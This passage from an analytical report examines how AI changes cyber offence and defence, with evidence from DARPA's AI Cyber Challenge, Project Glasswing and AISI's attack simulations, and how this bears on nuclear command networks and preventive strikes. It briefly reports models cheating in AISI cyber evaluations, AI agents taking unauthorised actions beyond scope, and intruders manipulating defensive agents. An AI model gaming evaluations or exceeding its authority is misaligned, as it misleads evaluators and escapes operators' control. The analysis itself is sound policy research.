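To remove a flaw, defenders have to

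1. find a place where the code might fail,
2. confirm that the failure is real and serious,
3. write and test a repair, called a patch, and
4. install the patch on every machine that runs the software.

Attackers and defenders both have to find and confirm a flaw, so a tool that finds flaws faster helps both. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Because the attacker needs only one exploit that works on one unpatched machine, the defender is safe only when every machine has the patch. Releasing a patch can help attackers for a while, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

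### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. The organisers planted 63 flaws in the code, and the systems could also find real ones. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for all seven teams, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* groups the real flaws by programming language.

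| | Planted flaws | Real flaws in C code | Real flaws in Java code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 of 63 (86%) | 6 | 12 |
| Patched | 43 of 63 (68%) | 0 | 11 |

In the semifinal, a year before the final, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the competition's data and the teams' code. Some of the researchers had competed, but they also report the systems' failures. An ordinary testing tool that runs a program on many altered inputs could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws without AI. The teams' systems found 22 that this tool missed, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input the code expected. But the systems also missed some easy flaws because of crashes and full disks. The winner scored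 nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running after those of its closest rivals had stopped.

Zhang and colleagues' most important finding for defence is that many AI-written patches that passed automatic checks were still faulty. They gave two AI repair programs proof of each planted flaw, then had two people review every patch that passed. One program produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but the reviewers rejected those for 20 (38%). The other produced passing patches for 57, and the reviewers rejected those for 26 (46%). Some rejected patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and others changed what the software did or added a new flaw. Both programs used a language model from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Among the competing systems, the top two teams' patches were correct about 84% and 79% of the time, compared with 32% and 23%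 for two other teams.

The competition was easier than real defence in several ways. The organisers supplied programs that fed inputs to the code, which gave the systems a place to start. In two-thirds of the scored projects, the systems only had to examine recent changes to the code. Nobody had to install the patches on working machines.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased language model called Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to search their own software for flaws. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

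Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws of all kinds. The more serious ones had got this far by 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security specialists | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
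| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some flaws counted at one stage were not counted at the stage before, because Anthropic sent some unchecked to maintainers who asked for them. Of the model's reports that were checked, 91% described real flaws. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they had received, and Anthropic had yet to send another 827 confirmed flaws.

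Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and by convention finders wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers are overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this figure presumably covers only finished patches, which may have been the easiest.

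Repair was faster when the people searching for flaws owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using a weaker, publicly available Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own software. Military organisations also own some of their code, so they may avoid the bottleneck that volunteers face.

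These are a developer's figures about its own product. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. The publication convention explains some of the delay, and publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. But until Anthropic releases the details, outsiders have to trust the company and the six security firms that checked most of the sample.

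In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. It predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. It built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

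The April figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May figures come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The latest figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released in July and updated in August.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
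|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| July–August | Most capable US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

In May the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, focused on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

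With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six successes could be luck. The rise in the average number of steps is better evidence of progress. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed task does not always demonstrate the intended skill.

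The simulation is also easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers ensured that a route to full control exists. No defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. To complete all 32 steps 60% of the time, a model needs an average success rate of about 98% at each step. If defenders also had an independent 5% chance at each step of catching and removing the intruder, the model would complete the attack only about 12% of the time. An attacker who could try ten times against defenders who did not learn from earlier attempts would still have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI therefore concludes only that such models can attack small, weakly defended networks, and it is building tests with active defences.

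Kimi K3 scored lowest of the models that completed the attack, but it may matter most for how the capability spreads, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. In a separate comparison, AISI estimated that two other open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. With a gap this short, restricting access to a new model gives defenders only months to prepare.

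### GPT-6 Astra and restricted access

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and classified it as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

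That claim is much stronger than AISI's, because AISI's simulation contains no well-protected systems. But the claim is the developer's own classification of its product, and it includes no success rate against any particular kind of target.

OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers and planned to follow with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also isolated the model more strictly and encrypted stored copies of it.

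Restricted access favours defenders only if those who need it receive it. The operators of Russian and Chinese command networks presumably will not, so they may regard the programme as giving America a head start in finding flaws in their systems. Schelling suggested that the richer side should help improve the poorer side's warning system, which would support sharing defensive tools with rivals. But rivals could also use those tools to find flaws in American networks.

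### How long a system stays exposed

The effect of faster AI on a defender's safety depends on how soon after a flaw is discovered an attacker can exploit it and the defender can patch every machine. If the attacker needs E days and the defender needs R days, the system is exposed for R − E days, or not at all if R is smaller than E.

| | Exploitation takes | Repair takes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
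| Ordinary system before AI | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Ordinary system with AI on both sides | 1 day | 20 days | 19 days |
| System patched once a year, before AI | 30 days | 365 days | 335 days |
| System patched once a year, with AI | 1 day | 365 days | 364 days |

In this example, AI saves the attacker 29 days, so the defender is better off only if AI shortens repair by more than 29 days. The ordinary system's owner gains because repair takes 40 days less. The owner of the system patched once a year gains nothing from faster patch writing, because the patches still wait for the annual update. That system's exposure rises by 29 days.

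A minority of slowly patched machines can cancel most of the gain from AI across an organisation. If 80% of its machines follow the ordinary schedule and 20% receive patches once a year, AI reduces the average exposure only from 91 days to 88. An attacker who needs only one machine may target the one that is patched last.

The example assumes that attackers and defenders learn of the flaw on the same day. Defenders do better if they find it first and keep it secret until they have installed the patch, as Project Glasswing's partners try to do, and worse if an attacker has known about it for years. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that installing patches has usually taken much longer than writing them, because updates can interrupt service or cause failures of their own. Since writing time has rarely been the main problem, he expects AI to help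 defence more by speeding up the testing of patches than by writing them.

### Why the balance may change as AI improves

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2021), which Lohn cites, that when both sides invest more in the same capability, the extra investment may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Searching for software flaws is one of their examples.

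A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the other side. If the defender patches every flaw it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p). The last column below shows the result if the defender patches only 14% of the flaws it finds, the share in Anthropic's May figures.

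| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender patches all it finds | Usable flaws if it patches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 79 |
| 99% | 1 | 85 |

In the model, better searching helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that it helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left for only the attacker to find. If patching is slow, every improvement in searching helps the attacker. The model is consistent with the results from Project Glasswing, where maintainers were receiving reports faster than they could act on them. The benefits of AI defence may therefore depend more on how many people are available to check and install patches than on the next AI model.

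In the model, attackers and defenders search independently, which may be too pessimistic. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and patches quickly will leave fewer usable flaws than the model predicts. But an attacker may need only one. Even in the best case in the table, where an average of one usable flaw is left, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one. That risk may be acceptable for an online shop, but it may not be for a system that carries launch orders.

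Lohn reviewed nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its general character. From these he derived 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side will benefit. He calls his assessments preliminary.

Some effects he lists would favour defenders. AI could review huge amounts of neglected code, a dull task people lack time for. It could help small organisations follow standard security advice, which is often simple but laborious. Defenders can also run large models on their own computers, whereas an intruder has to either make do with little computing power or send data out and risk discovery.

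Other effects would favour attackers. AI will produce more software that needs protection, and attackers can deceive AI components. If a few models write most of the world's code, the same mistake may appear in many systems. Lohn notes, however, that developers can instruct a model to vary the code it writes.

### What carries over to nuclear command networks

NC3 networks contain much software that is old, isolated from the internet, custom-built and slow to update. These features both help and hinder defenders.

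The test results are a less reliable guide to how well AI would work on older military software. DARPA's competition used only C and Java, which are common and have many public examples. Older military programs may use languages that are rare in AI models' training data, much as images of mobile launchers are rare in the training data of image-recognition programs. AI could translate old code into languages that prevent some kinds of flaw, but replacing a program that has worked for decades may introduce new flaws.

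Anyone can scan open-source code for flaws, but an attacker would first have to steal the code of custom-built software, such as that of a command network. If only the owner can search that code with AI, better AI mainly helps the owner. However, few outsiders have checked such code, so it may contain more flaws to begin with.

Even with a better exploit, an attacker still has to get it into an isolated network. Suppose AI can write an exploit in one day, but delivering it through an insider or a tampered component takes another 300. A system patched once a year would then be exposed for 64 days, compared with 364 days if delivery took no time. Lohn warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could work inside an isolated network without instructions from outside. But they would need a lot of computing power there, which defenders might notice. Isolation also hinders defence,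 because bringing a large AI model into a classified network is difficult.

Slow updating is the biggest obstacle. A patch that stops a crash but changes how the software handles launch orders could be worse than the flaw. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers rejected more than a third of the AI patches that had passed automatic checks. The owner would therefore need people to review each patch and test it on a copy of the system. These precautions delay repairs, but skipping them to reduce exposure would risk installing a patch that breaks the network.

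The civilian services that support a nuclear command network, such as electricity and commercial communications, run software more like the software in the tests than the network's own. The companies that provide these services can use the same tools as other businesses to find and repair flaws. Securing the services would leave attackers fewer ways to disrupt nuclear forces without touching the launch system.

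### Confidence in retaliation and fear of hidden flaws

AI defence could make a state more confident that it can retaliate. Suppose the state's command network has 20 serious flaws, and a rival has a 5% chance of knowing how to exploit each one, independent of the others. The rival has a 64% chance of being able to exploit at least one. If the state uses AI to find and patch 15 of the flaws, that chance falls to 23%, and the state has less reason to adopt risky launch policies.

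The same search could also frighten its leaders. Suppose they had believed that the network contained only two serious flaws, which would have given the rival a 10% chance of success. They now learn that their engineers have patched 15 and that about five probably remain. The network is much safer than before, but the leaders' estimate of the rival's chance has risen to 23%. If they also believe that AI has raised the rival's chance of using each remaining flaw to 20%, their estimate rises to 67%.

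How a government reacts may depend on whether it can estimate what its search has missed. It can make this estimate by having two teams search separately. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain undiscovered. But if both teams use similar AI models with the same weaknesses, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

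A repair also does little for deterrence if a rival still believes it can block a launch through secret access that no longer works. The state that made the repair could announce that it regularly searches its command network for flaws and patches them, without describing any particular flaw. This would give any rival with secret access reason to doubt that it still works. Rivals would be more likely to believe the announcement if the state had a good record of securing its other networks.

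AI could also change how long attackers are willing to wait before using a software flaw. Lohn suggests that if defenders find flaws sooner, attackers may feel pressure to use them before they are fixed. In a nuclear crisis, a state with access to its rival's command network might then act early. But if AI lets attackers find new flaws whenever they need them, losing one matters less. Attackers would also have less reason to break into a rival's network years in advance, so the rival would see fewer intrusions that it could mistake for preparation to attack. Lohn does not predict which effect will be stronger. The pressure to act early seems more likely in a network where flaws are rare and hard to reach.

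### Autonomous defence near nuclear systems

Attacks can move faster than people, which is a reason to let AI agents respond to intruders on their own. In tests in 2026, however, AI agents sometimes took actions that their operators had not authorised.

An agent that exceeds its instructions while defending an office network may cause an expensive interruption. Near nuclear systems, it might disconnect a warning sensor that it wrongly considered compromised, and commanders could mistake the loss of its signal for the start of an attack. It might also pursue an intruder into a foreign network. If that network served a rival's nuclear forces, the rival could not tell that no government had ordered the intrusion.

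Even rare errors would matter because agents act so often. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day and exceeded its authority once in 10,000 actions would do so every ten days on average. An attacker might also provoke such errors. Lohn warns that an intruder who can manipulate a defensive agent may not need to damage anything, because the agent will shut systems down itself.

The safest way to use AI is therefore to have it search a copy of the software on separate computers and propose patches for people to review and install. The limits on the AI should be physical, such as having no connection to the live network, because some agents have failed to follow instructions to stay within scope. This is slower than an automatic response, but finding and patching flaws in peacetime does not require a response within seconds. Where defenders do need one, they could give the agent a short list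 of reversible actions, such as raising an alarm or isolating an office computer, and keep it away from anything that carries warnings or launch orders.

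## Case histories of attacks made to forestall a threat

States have used malicious code, drones and missiles to disable weapons and nuclear equipment before an opponent could use them. Much of the evidence comes from the attackers, and many of their claims about damage and AI have no independent confirmation.

### Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

In the 2000s, a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed some of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the form needed for reactors and bombs. *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI* (Frankel and Mednick, 2025) reports that Israel and the United States are widely believed to have created the worm. Neither government has officially said so.

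The enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet worm probably arrived on a portable drive. It used several zero-day vulnerabilities to spread and did damage only when it reached the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. It then changed the centrifuges' speed until they failed, while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings.

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. At about that time Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and outside analysts attribute many of the replacements to Stuxnet. A programme that lost a ninth of its machines for a year would fall only about six weeks behind. The New York Times reporter David Sanger reported that American officials privately estimated a delay of 18 months to two years. That estimate is plausible only if Iranian engineers also lost much time looking for the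 cause of the failures.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider cites Lindsay's judgement that the Stuxnet worm's physical effects were short-lived. Iran could remove the worm once it knew what to look for, and it later installed more centrifuges. Iran did not respond with military force, but it built up its own cyber forces. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on US banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, although Iran also had other motives for those attacks. There is no reliable account of AI being used in Stuxnet.

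### North Korea's missile tests

"Left of launch" is a military term for stopping a missile before it takes off, so called because timelines usually run from left to right. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, in the hope of making test launches fail. Soon after the order, an unusual number did fail. In 2016 North Korea launched its Musudan missile eight times, and seven launches failed.

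It is doubtful whether sabotage caused the failures. New missiles often fail, and the Musudan had a difficult engine based on a Soviet design. If such a missile normally failed half the time, the chance of seven or more failures in eight launches would be only about 4%, which would make sabotage a reasonable suspicion. If it normally failed three-quarters of the time, the chance would be 37%. Sceptics such as the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis also pointed out that other North Korean missiles, which the United States presumably also wanted to stop, were flying successfully.

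North Korea switched to a different missile engine in 2017 and by the end of that year had tested the Hwasong-15, which can reach the United States. If the sabotage worked, it may therefore have delayed one missile and hastened the move to a better one. Public reports do not describe any use of AI in the sabotage.

Making a missile test fail is also much easier than stopping an attack. An engineer who has tampered with a component can wait for the next test, but in a war the sabotage would have to work on nearly every missile at once. Attempting sabotage in a crisis could be dangerous, because a 2022 North Korean law, which Schneider quotes, threatens nuclear use if leaders judge that an attack on "important strategic objects" is coming.

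### Measuring whether cyber operations lead to violence

Schneider draws on the work of several researchers who looked for a general pattern across many cases. For *Cyber War Versus Cyber Realities* (2015), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected about 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They rated each incident's severity and compared the two states' relations before and after it. Most incidents were minor, and few had a measurable effect on relations. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), which they wrote with Benjamin Jensen, extended the data to 192 operations between 2000 and 2014. It found that states mostly used cyber operations for spying and limited disruption, and that these rarely escalated.

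Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyber attacks and about 26,000 violent events during the war in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. Cyber attacks by either side had little or no effect on the fighting, and the hackers seemed to have trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

These findings are good evidence that ordinary cyber operations do not push states towards war. But the data include almost no attacks on nuclear forces. Even if none of 110 incidents had led to serious violence, the true rate could be as high as 2.7% per incident, and the rate for intrusions into launch systems could be higher still. The data also leave out operations that stayed secret. Governments may also choose cyber operations when they already want to avoid a war, in which case their intentions would partly explain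 the calm that follows.

### Searching partners' networks by invitation

A state can also forestall some threats without attacking. Since 2018 US Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, has sent small teams abroad to look for intruders in the networks of countries that invite them. By 2023 it had made nearly 50 of these "hunt forward" deployments to about 20 countries. The host country removes whatever the team finds. The United States learns which tools Russian or Chinese hackers are using and can protect its own networks against those tools, often before the hackers try them there.

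A team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 until shortly before Russia invaded in February 2022, and helped to find malicious code. Such a team can search only the networks whose owners have let it in, however, and on the day of the invasion Russian hackers still disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used.

Hunt-forward missions largely avoid the problem that Buchanan describes, in which a defender breaks into a rival's network and seems to be preparing an attack. The rival loses its unauthorised access to the host's network, but its own systems remain untouched. It may still suspect that the visiting team is helping the host prepare attacks, and the host has to trust the team not to leave itself a way back in. Software that flags unusual behaviour would suit this work well, but public accounts do not establish how much the teams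 rely on AI.

### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small drones hidden in trucks and driven deep into the country. The bombers had been firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and many of them can also carry nuclear weapons. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU targeted five airbases and hit aircraft at four. The attack on the fifth failed because the munitions exploded on the way. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, one of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine and had seemed out of reach.

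The SBU said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft and 34% of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, Kyiv Post reported. If all 41 were carriers, Russia would have had about 120. But the SBU's list, in Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, also includes radar planes, transports and tankers, so the 34% probably does not refer to all 41 aircraft. Großwald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead* counts fewer losses, with at least 12 bombers destroyed and others possibly damaged. Twelve bombers would be a tenth of a fleet of 120.

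The SBU also said that the drones combined AI with human operators, and that if a drone lost its signal, software took over and followed a planned route to the target. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion* adds that developers used old bombers in a museum at Poltava to train the software to recognise aircraft and strike their weak points. The museum bombers would have provided the kind of real examples that Loss describes as scarce for mobile launchers, and parked bombers are much easier to recognise than camouflaged launchers. All of these claims come from the Ukrainian side, and they do not establish how many of the hits depended on the software.

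Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, allows nuclear use after an attack that would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Losing even a third of its bombers would not have come close to disrupting this ability, because Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines.

### The fighting between India and Pakistan

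In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the strikes as mainly a coercive signal. Pakistan had expected an attack and had tried to reduce the number of people at likely targets, so the strikes probably did little direct damage to the groups. They were closer to deterrence by punishment than to an attempt to disable a threat.

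Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day, then sent waves of drones. India attacked air-defence radars, which left Pakistan less able to stop later strikes, and on the night of 9–10 May it hit at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan airbase. The base shares a large military compound with the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. Although the two are more than a kilometre apart, the strike alarmed senior American officials, according to a New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. Indian media also reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared for its command system.

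A more serious claim is that India hit the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is said to have an underground nuclear storage site. India's air force denied it within days. *Did India Strike Pakistan's Alleged Nuclear Site Kirana Hills* (Suryavanshi, 2025) reported that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said no radiation had been released in Pakistan. The Stimson Center found minimal evidence for the claim, mostly false stories of leaks and videos of unknown origin. Months later, an analyst published satellite images that he believed showed a point of impact in the hills, according to Zee News' *Was Kirana Hills targeted*.

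General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer during the fighting, said in August 2026 that India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it, to hunt for radars around Sargodha, about 10 km from the hills. Each could fly for about two hours. In The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor* (2026), Chauhan suggests that one found no radar, ran out of time and came down on a hill. The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026) reports that Pakistan rejected his account and said the fighting had compromised none of its strategic assets.

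The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) nevertheless treats an Indian attack on nuclear-related infrastructure as a fact, and as an example of what autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could do. The public evidence does not support such a strong claim. Chauhan was guessing about an accident, and a munition that homes in on radar signals does not need modern AI. If his guess is right, a weapon meant for a conventional radar landed beside a suspected nuclear store because it found no better target. Inadvertent escalation might begin this way.

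India claims to have used AI elsewhere in the fighting. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the Indian Army combined live sensor data with 26 years of records to track Pakistani troop movements. The 94 per cent figure is the army's own and concerns ground forces near the border, so it is weak evidence of how well AI could find hidden nuclear weapons.

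### Why restraint in these cases may not carry over

Russia and Pakistan both suffered attacks on or near forces connected with their nuclear weapons, and neither used those weapons. The Stimson Center notes that in Pakistan's case, open nuclear threats were rarer than in many earlier crises with India. These outcomes are encouraging, but two cases provide little evidence. If each had carried a 30% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 49% chance that neither would lead to it.

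The attackers also chose these cases, presumably because they expected restraint. Suppose governments could make 100 attacks of this kind, of which 90 carry a 0.1% risk of nuclear retaliation and 10 carry a 20% risk. If they can tell the two groups apart and make only the 90 safer attacks, they will probably see no nuclear retaliation. Yet the average risk across all 100 is about 2%, roughly 20 times the risk of the attacks they made. A government that relied on this record to justify one of the other ten attacks would be making a serious mistake.

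None of the attacks threatened a state's whole nuclear arsenal. Theory predicts that a state is under the most pressure to use nuclear weapons early when it expects to lose its ability to retaliate, and neither Moscow nor Islamabad had reason to expect that. India and Pakistan have about 170 warheads each, and there is no good evidence that India destroyed any of Pakistan's. The theory would therefore predict the restraint that Russia and Pakistan showed in 2025. The cases do not test its more dangerous prediction, about how much pressure a state would face if it did expect to lose its ability to retaliate.

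Luck and outside help may also have mattered. Chauhan said India had decided in advance that it would always deliver the last strike. If Pakistan had followed the same rule, neither side could have stopped. The Stimson Center credits the United States with a major role in ending the fighting, particularly in its final hours.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites as well. The war lasted 12 days. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that commandos on the ground had been pivotal because they enabled Israeli aircraft to bomb Iran repeatedly without loss. The officials said Israel had destroyed about half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80% of its launchers.

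The second figure is far higher than the Israeli claim recorded by CSIS, which was 120 launchers, or a third of the force. If Iran started with 360 launchers, it would have kept 240 according to the claim CSIS recorded and 72 according to the higher figure. The higher figure warrants some caution because it came from officials speaking anonymously about their own side's success.

AI played a supporting part, since spies first had to gather the data for it to process. One Israeli officer said that AI helped analysts sift quickly through the large amounts of data Israel had obtained, according to Euronews (2025). Winter-Levy worries most about this kind of advantage because a rival cannot observe it.

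### The campaign against Iran in 2026

The United States began a much larger air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes on average. More than 2,000 of them belonged to Iran's command-and-control system.

This campaign provides the best-documented use of AI in any of these cases, because named officials described it in public. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how commanders used the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir. It worked in four steps:

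1. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It listed possible targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications sites, and ranked them by importance.
3. It suggested which unit should attack each target, by what route and with which weapon.
4. After a strike it used the damage reports to produce a new list, within minutes.

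The system had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that several armed forces already used AI in targeting, but that the scale and pace seemed new.

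Speed can do harm if people cannot check the results. On the first day an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps did not show its change of use. Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Whoever made the mistake, a faster system acts sooner on outdated maps. In a war with a nuclear-armed state, a similar error could put a nuclear command post on a list of conventional targets.

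Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign does not show how a nuclear power would react. Other governments will still have noticed how quickly the United States could list and attack command posts. They may be somewhat reassured that the bombing lasted 38 days and faced weakened air defences, whereas a strike meant to disarm an opponent would have to succeed within minutes or hours.

### What happened to Iran's uranium

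The strikes of 2025 badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left the outside world knowing little about its nuclear material. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. This would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran denies seeking any.

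IAEA inspectors should check such material every month. After the war Iran kept them away from the damaged sites, and by November 2025 the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared stocks there, according to its report, quoted in PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*. That month Iran also ended an agreement made in Cairo to resume inspections (IAEA, 2026). By February 2026 the agency could not give the size or location of the stockpile. It was relying partly on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan but not what they carried.

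This loss of information can lead to further attacks. A government that no longer knows where the uranium is may assume the worst, though it cannot be sure that another strike would destroy the uranium. Two weeks after the war began, Israel was preparing to resume operations if Iran tried to rebuild its nuclear and missile programmes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025). Iran, meanwhile, was hunting for Israeli spies, whose reports might have shown whether it was rebuilding them.

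The effect on Iran's intentions may take much longer to appear. Its leaders could decide that only a bomb would have protected them, or that any attempt to build one would bring another war. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor looked like a clear success at first, but Iraq then started a larger, more secret weapons programme. Inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War, ten years later.

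## Wargames and experiments with people and AI models

Researchers have put officials, members of parliament, ordinary citizens and AI models into hypothetical crises and recorded what they chose. Some of these experiments test directly whether a preventive capability makes its owner more willing to attack.

### What an experiment can establish

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to slightly different versions of a story and ask everyone the same questions. In an experimental wargame, players work through a crisis and decide what their country does, and the researchers change one condition between groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their choices probably comes from the changed condition.

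Wargames and experiments can provide evidence of how a new weapon affects decisions, but they don't measure the probability of war. Suppose 20% of teams with the weapon use nuclear arms in a game, compared with 10% of teams without it. The difference is evidence that the weapon makes people more willing to use nuclear arms. But the 20% depends on how desperate the designers made the crisis, and most real crises never become that desperate.

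The choice of method can also affect the results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with a wargame called SIGNAL, both testing whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular military uses make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Players who face the other side's reply may be more careful than people filling in a questionnaire.

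### A secret way into a rival's command network

The wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* is the most direct test of whether people use a preventive cyber capability once they have one. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The players faced two crises, one more intense than the other.

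The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions:

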